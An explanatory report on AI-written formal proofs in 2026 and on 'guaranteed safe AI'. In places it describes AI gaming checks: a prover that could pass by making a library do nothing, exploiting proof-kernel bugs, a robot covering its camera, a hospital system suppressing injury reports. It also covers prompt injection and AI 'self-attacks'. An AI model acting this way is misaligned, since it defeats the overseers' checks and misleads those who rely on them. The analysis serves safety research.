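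The developers of Curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library in the family of code that Signal relies on, reported that three people spent five months verifying it. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system called CryptoProver that constructed a new, independent proof for the same library without changing its code. People supplied only a high-level description of what the library's functions should do, and the system worked out the specifications of the internal parts. It also verified an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher that had no earlier proof.

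### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the larger of the year's two main results. Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries.

Writing a specification for each library would have taken a long time, so they reused tests that already existed. A fuzzer runs a program on enormous numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and waits for it to crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for open-source projects. Each project supplies a harness, a short program that passes the fuzzer's bytes to the library. Lim and colleagues, who were not part of the project, describe how it turns a harness into a theorem:

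1. A compiler combines the harness and the library into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design. For C and C++ code it adds checks that turn an invalid memory access into a crash, where the program might otherwise have carried on with corrupted data.
2. Software combines this program with formal models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem automatically.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
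4. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library. The software then generates a new theorem for the repaired version, and Claude proves that one.

The theorem is that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers wrote into the code). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) stresses that this holds within a modelled computing environment. There are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs of that size, so fuzzing could only ever try a tiny fraction of them. The theorem covers them all, including damaged and malicious files. Some harnesses test for more than crashes, for example by compressing data, decompressing it and checking that the result matches the original, and the theorem covers those checks too.

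Claude could cheat in the fourth step by making the library do nothing, since it would then never crash. The developers therefore penalised repairs, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a repair affects, and logged and audited every change.

Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, according to the headline of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*. The proofs cover 239 harnesses. A program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). That is about 33 lines per instruction. Since a line of C usually compiles to several instructions, these proofs are much longer than seL4's relative to the code they verify, and they take less human labour only because AI writes them.

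While working on these proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. OpenNET reports that they include logic errors and CVE-2026-56132, a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try. In a separate proof, Claude showed that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib compression conforms to its published standard. Conformance is a stronger property than not crashing, since a compression program could finish normally and still produce incorrect output.

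The machine model limits the result to single-threaded programs on RISC-V that contain all their library code in one file. Most laptops and phones use other processors, and the proof does not cover the repaired source code when it is compiled for them. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a first proof for a complete Linux program on x86, the more complicated design that many PCs and servers use. The RISC-V proof also does not cover older releases of a library that lack Claude's repairs.

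### One way of using a library

Lim and colleagues object that a harness usually exercises a library in only one way. Their example is a small library that opens a stream of data, reads from it as often as the caller likes, and closes it. Before each read, the library should cap the requested length at the number of bytes remaining, but it mistakenly caps it at the total length of the stream. If a program opens a 64-byte stream and reads 40 bytes twice, the second read returns the last 24 bytes of the stream and then 16 bytes from the memory beyond it.

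A typical harness for this library would read only once, and the first read always works, so the theorem about the harness is true even though the library has a serious bug.

Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the libraries with published proofs and found that the harnesses called an average of 22.1% of a library's functions. They then had AI agents write replacement harnesses, which the researchers checked by hand. Each replacement treats its input as a list of commands, such as "open", "read 40 bytes" or "close", and carries out any sequence the library's documentation allows.

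| Library | Functions called by the fuzz harness | Functions called by the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| zlib (compression) | 58.0% | 93.2% |
| bzip2 (compression) | 33.3% | 100.0% |
| libpcap (network traffic) | 9.4% | 88.7% |
| cJSON (data format) | 6.5% | 100.0% |
| Average of 29 | 22.1% | 89.3% |

A proof about a replacement harness would cover every program that uses those functions as documented. Lim and colleagues have released the harnesses as challenges for others to prove, and they expect the proofs to be harder. Each proof needs an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every permitted operation. For the stream, the invariant is that the reading position never passes the end. The faulty second read breaks it by moving the position to 80 in a stream of 64 bytes, so an attempted proof would expose the bug. Even without proofs, fuzzing real libraries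 with the new harnesses has already found new bugs.

They left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two libraries that encrypt internet connections. Each has more than 2,000 functions, and a harness covering that many would be too long for a person to review properly.

### Signal's encryption, down to machine code

A proof about a cryptographic protocol usually covers the protocol on paper, and the attack on Wi-Fi worked because real devices did something the model left out. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind (2026) tried to close that gap for Signal, the encrypted messaging app. They describe their proofs as the first to connect a protocol's security to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

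An AI agent, guided by people, writes the specification in Lean. Other agents then search for proofs on their own, and a proof counts only if Lean's kernel verifies it against the approved specification. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, the announcement by Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), gives the figure as "over three million". The proofs depend on about 26,000 trusted lines, which contain the specification and a formal description of AArch64, a machine language common in phones.

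The proofs cover both the handshake that starts a conversation and the procedure that keeps changing the keys afterwards. They establish four properties:

- *Handshake secrecy.* Nobody else learns the key that the two people agree on.
- *Authentication.* A message really comes from its apparent sender.
- *Forward secrecy.* Someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages.
- *Post-compromise security.* Once the thief has lost access and both sides have exchanged fresh keys, the conversation is secret again.

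Some of the proofs are computational, meaning they are reductions like the one for Alice's authentication code. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), these cover attackers with ordinary computers and assume that the underlying cryptographic building blocks are secure, the kind of assumption that AI has begun to challenge. Other proofs are symbolic and make a stronger idealisation, treating encryption as impossible to break without the key. The guarantee against a future quantum attacker comes from a symbolic proof and covers only the secrecy of the handshake.

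The researchers proved these properties for a small command-line program that sets up conversations between two people and exchanges messages. The program is linked to libsignal, Signal's reference implementation. The proof does not cover the rest of libsignal, including key generation. If a phone generated predictable keys, an attacker could guess them and read the messages, and the theorems would still be true.

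To test the specification, the researchers put two historical bugs back into copies of the program. Machine-checked proofs showed that each bug violated one of the symbolic theorems. This is useful evidence because a specification as weak as the first one for sorting might have allowed both bugs. However, two bugs are a small sample, and the test did not involve the computational theorems. The project took four weeks, and the agents flagged about 1% of the code for closer human review.

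### What the kernel leaves unchecked

The specification is the largest worry. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, give an example from a benchmark by Cornish and colleagues (2026), who asked AI models to translate deliberately wrong reasoning into Lean. One step was "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The correct answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. A model translated the step but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and any conclusion follows from an impossible condition, so Lean will accept a proof that the answer is 51. Such a theorem is called vacuous. The rule about an empty list that Moon and Varshney's system once produced was also vacuous.

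Such mistranslations are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite an AI agent whose translations of graduate-level mathematics were valid Lean 89.5% of the time but faithful to the original only 60.5% of the time. In another benchmark, AI-written models of real software had almost perfect syntax but scored only about 46% on conformity with the software's behaviour. When asked to model the database etcd, Claude mostly reproduced the appendix of a paper about the algorithm that etcd uses. Using a second AI to review specifications helps only partly, since AI judges missed a quarter of the failures in one study. The two big projects of 2026 were less exposed to this problem, because Anthropic and Theorem generated their theorems mechanically and humans guided DeepMind's specifications.

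A dishonest author can make a false theorem look proved. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* presents six misleading Lean files, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Three of the six change what the symbols mean and pass every automatic check, including one by a separate kernel, so only a person reading the definitions can catch them. Two rely on extra axioms or placeholders, which Lean can list on request. The sixth skips the kernel during an ordinary build, and catching it requires a separate check of the finished file.

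Honest mistakes can also weaken a theorem. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that an error in the trusted definitions did so in the company's own project. Claude internally proved the stronger version, although the weaker one would have been easier. Succinct found most of its problems only after building a tool that made the trusted parts easier to review.

*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) points out that proofs about compiled programs remove the compiler from the trusted base and avoid the need to model each programming language separately. The machine model, which describes the processor and Linux processes, remains in the trusted base and needs to be checked against real machines. A model that records only the contents of memory and registers would also miss timing leaks.

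Finally, the kernel could have a bug that lets a false theorem through. Keles reports that people who discuss new Lean proofs now consider whether a language model might have exploited such a bug, but presents this only as a possibility. The risk grows with the skill of the model writing the proof, because a model that searches for any file the kernel will accept is in effect also searching for kernel bugs.

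Proof checkers can have exploitable bugs. Linux lets users load small programs, called BPF programs, into the kernel, and researchers have built checkers that admit such a program only if it comes with a valid proof of safety. *Keel* (2026) presents a checker that is itself proved correct. The paper also reports that fuzzing with about 64 million altered proofs exposed several bugs in a rival checker, BCF's, but no crash, hang or memory error in Keel. As the paper notes, fuzzing cannot add to Keel's proof, but it tests the proof's assumptions, such as that the compiler works correctly.

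### Bugs at the edges

Verified software also depends on unverified code. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) studied three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, where the proofs made false assumptions about files, networks or other software. A testing tool focused on these boundaries could detect 13 of the 16 automatically. Testing is therefore still worthwhile after a proof, and testers can use the list of assumptions to decide where to look.

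Later cases fit this pattern. In *who watches the watchers*, a programmer describes fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib and finding a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the support code that Lean programs use while running. The proof did not cover the runtime. Symbolic Software (2026) published five vulnerabilities in libraries from Cryspen, a company known for verified cryptography. The two firms are in a bitter dispute, and Cryspen responded with an article on the strengths and limits of formal verification.

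### Whether better AI makes guarantees cheaper

Many people hope that this kind of guarantee will become easier to produce as AI improves. A better model finds proofs faster, and the kernel checks them the same way. A finished theorem also doesn't weaken when attackers get better models. Other guarantees benefit less. Statistical bounds need the same number of trials however capable the model is, and networks get harder to verify as they grow, whereas an XML library stays roughly the same size. But these other guarantees do benefit, since AI helped to produce Moon and Varshney's proofs and the network verifier Vibecheck.

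Human labour has fallen sharply. If all nine people named on the Signal project worked on nothing else for its four weeks, they spent 36 person-weeks, compared with seL4's twenty person-years. This comparison somewhat overstates the reduction, because seL4's proof covers everything the code does, while the proofs for the 123 libraries mostly show only that they don't crash. It also leaves out the price of computing. Lim and colleagues list token cost as an unsolved problem, along with reusing proofs across libraries that share code.

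Reading specifications has not become easier nearly as fast as writing proofs has. The Signal project has 26,000 trusted lines, three times the number of lines of C in seL4. At 200 lines an hour, a careful reader would need 130 hours to read them. Lim and colleagues left OpenSSL out of their study because of the same limit on human attention. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by a thousand. Readers could once assume that a team had not spent years proving something trivial, and other experts scrutinised the few results there were. Keles therefore wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and state which properties of which program they have proved.

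Some software has no exact specification to prove it correct against. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Seat designers have guidelines and customers' wishes, but no formula. Making proofs easier to produce will not change that. We can prove that a messaging app encrypts a message for the chosen recipient, but nobody can yet define precisely, in Lean or otherwise, what it means for the screen to make clear who that recipient is.

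## Guarantees about effects in the world

The guarantees described so far concern what a computer does, such as the label a network gives a picture, the action an agent requests, or the memory a program uses. People usually care more about the consequences, so some researchers want to prove that an AI system's actions will not cause specified harms in the physical world.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed a bold early version of this idea in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They would build machines from simple components, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification, then combine these into larger machines whose proofs rely on the components' proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) repeats some of their examples, including a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens and an AI chip that stops working outside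 a permitted area or after a set time.

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, group this and several related proposals under the name *guaranteed safe AI*. They argue that testing cannot provide enough assurance for powerful systems, because it relies on future conditions resembling the tests, and a powerful system will change those conditions. They take civil engineering as their model. By their figures, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

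### World model, specification and verifier

The framework has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier tries to prove that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification.

More formally, a policy π is a rule that chooses the next action from past observations and actions. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what could happen next. The specification ψ assigns each policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, which could be the highest probability of harm that m allows under π. The guarantee is then

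ψ(π, m) ≤ ε,

where ε is the risk that society has decided to accept, ideally after public deliberation.

The world model returns a set of distributions because some outcomes have no known probability. For example, a model can include the constraint that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without assigning a probability to each lower value. The verifier must then consider the worst case in the set.

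In use, the components form a gate between the AI and the world:

1. The AI proposes an action, or a plan for a limited period.
2. The verifier checks it against the world model and the specification, and the system carries it out only if it passes.
3. A monitor compares what happens with what the world model allows.
4. If the two disagree, or if no proposal passes, a simpler backup controller brings the system to a safe state. Switching the system off is not always enough, for example when it is driving a car.

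Suppose an AI drives a train and proposes an action every second. The specification is that the train never passes a red signal. According to the world model, in one second the train's speed can increase by at most 0.5 metres per second, and braking reduces it by at least 0.6 metres per second. The train is travelling at 30 metres per second when the AI proposes to keep the power on.

In the next second, the train will travel at most 30.25 metres and reach at most 30.5 metres per second. The distance needed to stop from speed v with deceleration b is v²/2b, so the train will then need at most 30.5²/1.2, or about 775 metres. The verifier therefore approves the proposal if the signal is at least 806 metres away. If the signal is 800 metres away, the verifier rejects the proposal and the backup controller stops the train within 750 metres. After every approved second, the train still has room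 to stop. By induction, it never passes the signal whatever the AI proposes, and proving this doesn't require understanding how the AI works.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
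| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges assess the system | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models made by people | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | Tests generated at random from a template |
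| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Formal logic, with neural networks to recognise some concepts | Fuzzing that observes only inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | Fuzzing that also uses internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every case if it ran forever |
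| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same search, directed at likely failures first |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for a verifier at Level 8 or above on its scale. Network verifiers such as α,β-CROWN already aim for Level 9, but they usually prove statements about a network's outputs, without a world model that describes the effects of those outputs. Few useful specifications can be guaranteed with a Level 5 world model, which covers every possible world. For example, no braking rule protects a train in a world without friction, although a sorting program can meet its specification in any world.

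Engineers can write world models by hand for a well-understood machine. For more complicated environments, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write them as readable programs, or learning a probability distribution over many candidate theories from data. The most ambitious option is to derive models from the laws of physics, which would take immense computation. Dalrymple and colleagues expect real systems to combine rigorous models of some parts, such as sensors, with weaker models of others, such as people.

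### Defining harm

The train's specification fits in one sentence, but a general rule against harming people is much harder to write. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a household robot whose specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which states the goal but doesn't formalise it.

A formal definition has to settle what a harmful outcome is worse than. Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. One way to write this is

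P(harm if the system acts) − P(harm if it does nothing) ≤ ε.

Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of dying without an operation and a 5% chance with it. A rule that forbids any action with more than a 1% risk of death would rule out the operation, but the relative rule permits it because it compares the risk with that of doing nothing. But under the relative rule, doing nothing never counts as harm, even when a system in charge of a ventilator lets it stop.

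Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) avoid this problem by comparing the outcome with a default that depends on the context. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome worse for them than both the default and what an alternative action would have brought about. A patient on a ventilator can expect it to keep running, so letting it stop is harmful. The definition is precise once someone chooses the defaults and decides how good each outcome is, but people may disagree about both.

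Designers can also write a specification in terms of something easier to measure than harm. For example, a hospital's AI system might have to keep the number of reported injuries low, because that number normally reflects how safe the patients are. But the system could also lower the number by making injuries harder to report. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate if the system it governs is good at planning. They also note, correctly, that other approaches to AI safety need specifications. But a developer who only tests a system can revise a bad specification without having promised anyone a guarantee.

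### How model error dominates

The proof about the train assumes a particular braking force. If wet leaves on the rails halve that force, the train needs 1,500 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. The verifier will still approve full power 900 metres from the signal, and the train will pass it, because the world model overstates the braking force. The theorem is still true, since it covers only trains that brake as the model assumes.

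Let q be the probability that the world model is wrong in a way that matters. Let ε be the proved limit on harm if the model is right, and h the probability of harm if it is wrong. The overall risk is then at most

(1 − q)ε + qh.

Suppose a proof limits the chance of harm to one in a million if its model of the world is right, and the model has a 99% chance of being right. The proof doesn't cover the case where the model is wrong, so a safe calculation has to assume that harm is then certain. The overall limit is therefore 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01, or about 1%, which is ten thousand times the proved figure. Tightening the proved figure to one in a billion would lower the overall limit only from 1.000099% to 1.0000001%. To reduce the overall limit to about two in a million with the original proof, the designers would need to be 99.9999% sure of the model. No verifier can calculate the chance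 that the model is right, because that depends on how well the mathematics matches the world. Someone has to estimate it from experience, as engineers do with bridges.

Errors also accumulate over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most δ at each step. A policy proved safe for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. If δ is 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is about 99% for 100 steps and 37% for 10,000.

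One proposal is to approve plans for short periods and verify the system again before each new plan. This makes verification easier, but dividing ten thousand steps into a hundred short plans does not by itself reduce the total risk, since each plan has its own 1% risk. Shorter plans help if new observations reveal an error in the model before that error causes harm.

Designers can reduce q by making the model less precise. If the train's model assumes only half the braking force, it remains correct when there are leaves on the line. The verifier will then let a train travelling at 30 metres per second keep accelerating only if the signal is at least 1,581 metres away, instead of 806. Researchers call such a model a *sound over-approximation*, because it includes everything that can happen and some things that cannot. The drawback is that trains must slow down earlier and run further apart.

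### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that, in the near term, this approach will not produce strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by a defender of the approach, answers his five objections in detail.

*Proofs apply to symbols.* Dickson points out that engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but proved nothing about the landing itself. Mars missions have historically failed about half the time, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it. Structural engineers calculate how likely a bridge is to fail, but they call the result an estimate rather than a proof.

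The reply agrees that every guarantee is about a model, and relies on over-approximation to make the model sound. Martinez Suñe, who now works on the British programme, adds that the framework allows for a quantified risk and does not require a failure rate of zero. This answers Dickson's charge that advocates of the approach promise perfection, but not his main point, because a quantified risk is a guarantee only if the model is right and is otherwise an estimate, as with the bridge.

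*The world is too complicated.* Dickson argues that predicting whether an unknown virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. He sees even less hope of predicting whether a chatbot's answer will spread misinformation, since nobody knows who will read it or what they will do with it.

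Dickson's objection applies to Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal for a system that would reject any sequence usable for making pathogens or toxic substances, based on a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. A commenter on Dickson's post replied that he was attacking a stronger claim than the framework makes, since a synthesizer that cannot make *certain* pathogens only has to recognise those pathogens. That is a fair defence of the synthesizer example, but not of the broader proposal.

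The reply argues that one could show that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a body, by checking every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells and proving that no pair lets the virus in. Requiring such a proof would also block some useful gene therapies, so it is another over-approximation. The reply concedes that the wider defence system it builds on this idea is too hard for current capabilities. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, described proposals of this kind as requiring "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The check would also cover only infection, and not the harmful sequences Dickson mentions that someone inserts directly into a cell's DNA.

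The reply withdraws the claim for chatbots, on the grounds that natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. It describes the approach as suited to domains that science understands well and that are not dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as power grids and supply chains. This limit is sensible, but it excludes the most widely used AI systems.

*Nobody can measure the starting conditions.* A simulation needs data on the initial state of the world. Dickson cites a Google project that took years to map about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. The reply is convincing here, because a model that works with ranges doesn't need exact data. The verifier can protect the train, for example, without an exact figure for its braking force. However, the ranges must still contain the true values, and wide ranges may leave no useful action that the verifier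 can approve.

*AI will help too late.* Dickson accepts that AI will get better at proving theorems, but expects major help with modelling the world only from superintelligent systems, by which time the main dangers will already have arrived. The reply predicts that AI assistants will help much earlier by suggesting models and looking for counterexamples, while people audit the result. AI has since written proofs about ordinary software on a scale that neither side had seen in 2024, which removes the bottleneck of writing proofs. Modelling the world, the bottleneck Dickson stressed, remains because an error in a model of a cell, for example, can only be found by experiment, while a proof assistant can reject a wrong proof at once.

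*Nobody can check that a proof describes the machine in front of them.* The machine might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor, and a person using a chatbot over the internet cannot see it at all. Dickson expects such proofs to require continuous physical inspections. The reply proposes cryptographic signatures that tie a proof to a particular system, along with hardware that reveals tampering. These could show that nobody has replaced the software or opened the case, but not that the factory built the chip according to its design, so some inspection is still necessary.

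Dalrymple and colleagues also respond more generally to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They argue that an AI can seriously threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires sufficiently accurate models of the world, so such models must be possible. But an attacker needs to predict only the one plan it intends to carry out, while the defender's model must cover every plan that could cause harm. The attacker's model also doesn't have to be one that people can read and audit.

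### Why an adversary makes it harder

In the calculation of overall risk, h was the probability of harm if the model is wrong. Without an adversary, h may be small. If it is one in a thousand and q is still 1%, the overall risk is about 11 in a million. An adversary who knows the flaw can exploit it every time, which raises h to nearly 1 and the overall risk to about 1%. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but the adversary chooses conditions in which it is wrong, so its average accuracy is a poor measure of security.

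Attackers have used this method against computer hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that some formally verified systems have been vulnerable to attacks that exploit the physical properties of their hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that the electrical disturbance changes data in neighbouring rows. Ordinary programs almost never do this. A proof about software normally assumes that memory keeps its contents until a program changes them, and the attacker makes that assumption false.

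People can also unintentionally make a model inaccurate. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars after getting used to them. A model fitted to earlier traffic would then underestimate the danger, and more so if some drivers learned exactly how to make the cars give way.

One remedy is for the world model to list the actions people might take instead of predicting which ones they will take. The verifier must then prove that the system stays safe in every listed case. This gives an all-strategies guarantee against any adversary who stays within the list. However, the designers have to leave some possible behaviour out. If the list allows another driver to swerve into the car from the next lane at any moment, for example, the verifier cannot approve any trip on an ordinary road. A careful attacker will look for behaviour the designers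 omitted.

Monitoring also offers less protection against an adversary. If someone greases the rails just before a signal, the monitor can detect the weak braking only after the train starts to brake, when it may be too late to stop. An attacker who controls the sensors can also send readings that match the model's predictions. The reply to Dickson treats the monitor and the backup controller as further layers of defence, which is reasonable for gradual changes and random faults. But for deliberate attacks, the designers have to show that the monitor can detect each one early enough for the backup to work.

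### Where the approach works

The approach works best where a few measurements describe the danger and a simple action restores safety. The robot controller of Corsi and colleagues fits this description because its safety module can detect danger from measurements such as the distance to nearby obstacles. The controller had no safety violations in their experiments, but its certificates are only statistical.

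The best-known security result comes from HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. Ammann reports that its formally verified components, such as the seL4 microkernel, withstood sustained attacks by hired testers on real systems, including a helicopter. These components protect a vehicle against someone who tries to take over its software, but the proofs do not show that the helicopter will stay in the air.

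Other systems have succeeded without guarantees. The reply to Dickson describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The developers found the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat hardest to model, so they approximated it with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough to win games, but the reply acknowledges that nobody has certified how large its error can be. The robot can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in a train, because a missed shot only loses a point.

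### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put the framework into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, known as davidad, designed and initially directed it. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a verified gate.

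The programme had three parts. Theorists would develop a common language for world models, specifications and proofs. A machine-learning team would train AI systems to use it, and other teams would apply the results. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) reported that nine British research teams would work on applications in safety-critical sectors.

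ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in November 2025, shortly before applications for its main phase closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon gain the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for this work went to the mathematical tools instead.

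ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and moved its focus to cybersecurity, though existing projects could finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the original plan assumed companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which would have left room for safer, gated access. Advances in AI had proved that assumption wrong. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in the revised plan of May 2026 that timely international agreement on gated access had become less likely. The programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

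ARIA moved the programme's main demonstrations from the harder problem of guaranteeing effects in the physical world to proving properties of software, which Dickson considered tractable. ARIA does not say that it did so because physical-world guarantees had proved infeasible, so the change does not confirm his argument. It does, however, leave the original claim largely untested.

By early December 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets include software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. A further funding call offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that builds a security product, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. AI will help verify these products, and a separate team will use AI tools to attack them.

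Some work on the original problem continues. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams still developing ways to represent uncertainty and to certify a controller together with a world model. Another team, led by the company HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain, built mathematical models of its processes, and is now working with industrial partners to build and test applications. Ammann's plan still names power grids, transport and medical devices as later targets, but leaves open whether ARIA will invite another round of applications before the programme ends in late 2027.

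## What changes when the system itself can search for gaps

A safety case is a written argument that a machine is safe enough to use. It usually relies on failure rates, which are a fair guide only while nothing is searching for failures. An attacker does search for them, and a capable planning system can do so without any malicious person involved, because it compares many ways of completing a task and keeps the one that scores best, which sometimes exploits a gap in the rules.

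The main argument that safety and security merge as AI systems improve is that the system itself can search for gaps. If this argument is right, an average-case guarantee is not enough even for a system with no attackers, and its designers need what security engineers ask for, which is guarantees that hold for all inputs and all strategies. Part of the argument is arithmetic, but the rest is a claim about how real systems behave, and the evidence on that from 2026 is mixed.

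### How search makes a rare failure likely

Qi and colleagues mention a robot that has to keep its surroundings free of mess and disables its own vision so that it never finds any. Researchers call this *specification gaming*, which means satisfying a specification as written while defeating its purpose.

Suppose that such a robot gets a better score the less mess its camera records, and that no rule mentions the camera. One possible plan in 10,000 covers the lens, which earns a perfect score. A robot that picked its plans at random would cover the lens once in 10,000 tasks. Now suppose that the robot draws up N plans independently and carries out the one with the best score. If no honest plan scores as well, it covers the lens whenever at least one of the N plans does. With q for the share of such plans, the probability is

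1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

| Plans considered | One bad plan in 10,000 | One bad plan in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 9.5% |
| 10,000,000 | Practically 100% | 99.995% |

Making bad plans a hundred times rarer stops helping once the planner considers a hundred times as many plans. The robot can choose a bad plan just by comparing scores, without intending to deceive anyone.

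The assumption about honest plans matters a great deal. Let r be the share of plans that clean the room perfectly, and suppose that the robot chooses at random among the plans with the top score. The probability that it covers the lens is then

q/(q + r) × (1 − (1 − q − r)ᴺ).

If r is one in a hundred and q is one in 10,000, the chance that the search ends with a covered lens stays below 1% however long the robot searches. If the carpet has a stain that will not come out, r is zero, the formula reduces to the earlier one, and a long search almost always ends with a covered lens. Tasks without an honest solution are therefore much more dangerous than ordinary ones. If the designers correct the score so that a covered lens counts as a failure, more search makes the robot better at cleaning.

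The first formula also describes an outside attacker who keeps trying, where q is the chance that one attempt succeeds and N is the number of attempts. It assumes that the attempts succeed or fail independently, which is often false. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of having a certain flaw, and each attempt on a flawed system has a 1% chance of success. A single attempt then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, as before. But the chance that at least one of 100,000 attempts succeeds is only about 1%, because every attempt fails if the system lacks the flaw. The formula can also underestimate the risk, since a good attacker learns from each failure.

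If a proof shows that no strategy in a given class succeeds, q is exactly zero for that class, and the chance of success stays zero after any number of attempts. With only a low measured rate, the chance of at least one success can grow as attempts accumulate. This is the mathematical reason to prefer worst-case guarantees when something is searching for gaps, although the search can still succeed by violating the proof's assumptions.

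### Who or what does the searching

A person can use a capable model to look for weaknesses in someone else's system. This is an ordinary security problem with a faster and cheaper attacker, so N rises and perhaps q as well. An outsider can also use prompt injection to turn an agent against its owner. The attacker then supplies only a goal, and the agent searches with its owner's permissions.

An agent can also search for gaps when nobody intends harm, looking for a way past a boundary that blocks the task its owner gave it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers a version of this called "AI self-attacks", in which an AI system attacks the infrastructure it runs on. The paper's agenda draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. It ranks threat modelling for self-attacks fifth among all priorities for cost-effectiveness,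 and formal verification of security properties ninth for importance. Several of the writers work for companies that sell security assessments or tools for overseeing agents. The paper discloses this, and RAND, the research institute where some of the others work, had independent reviewers check for bias.

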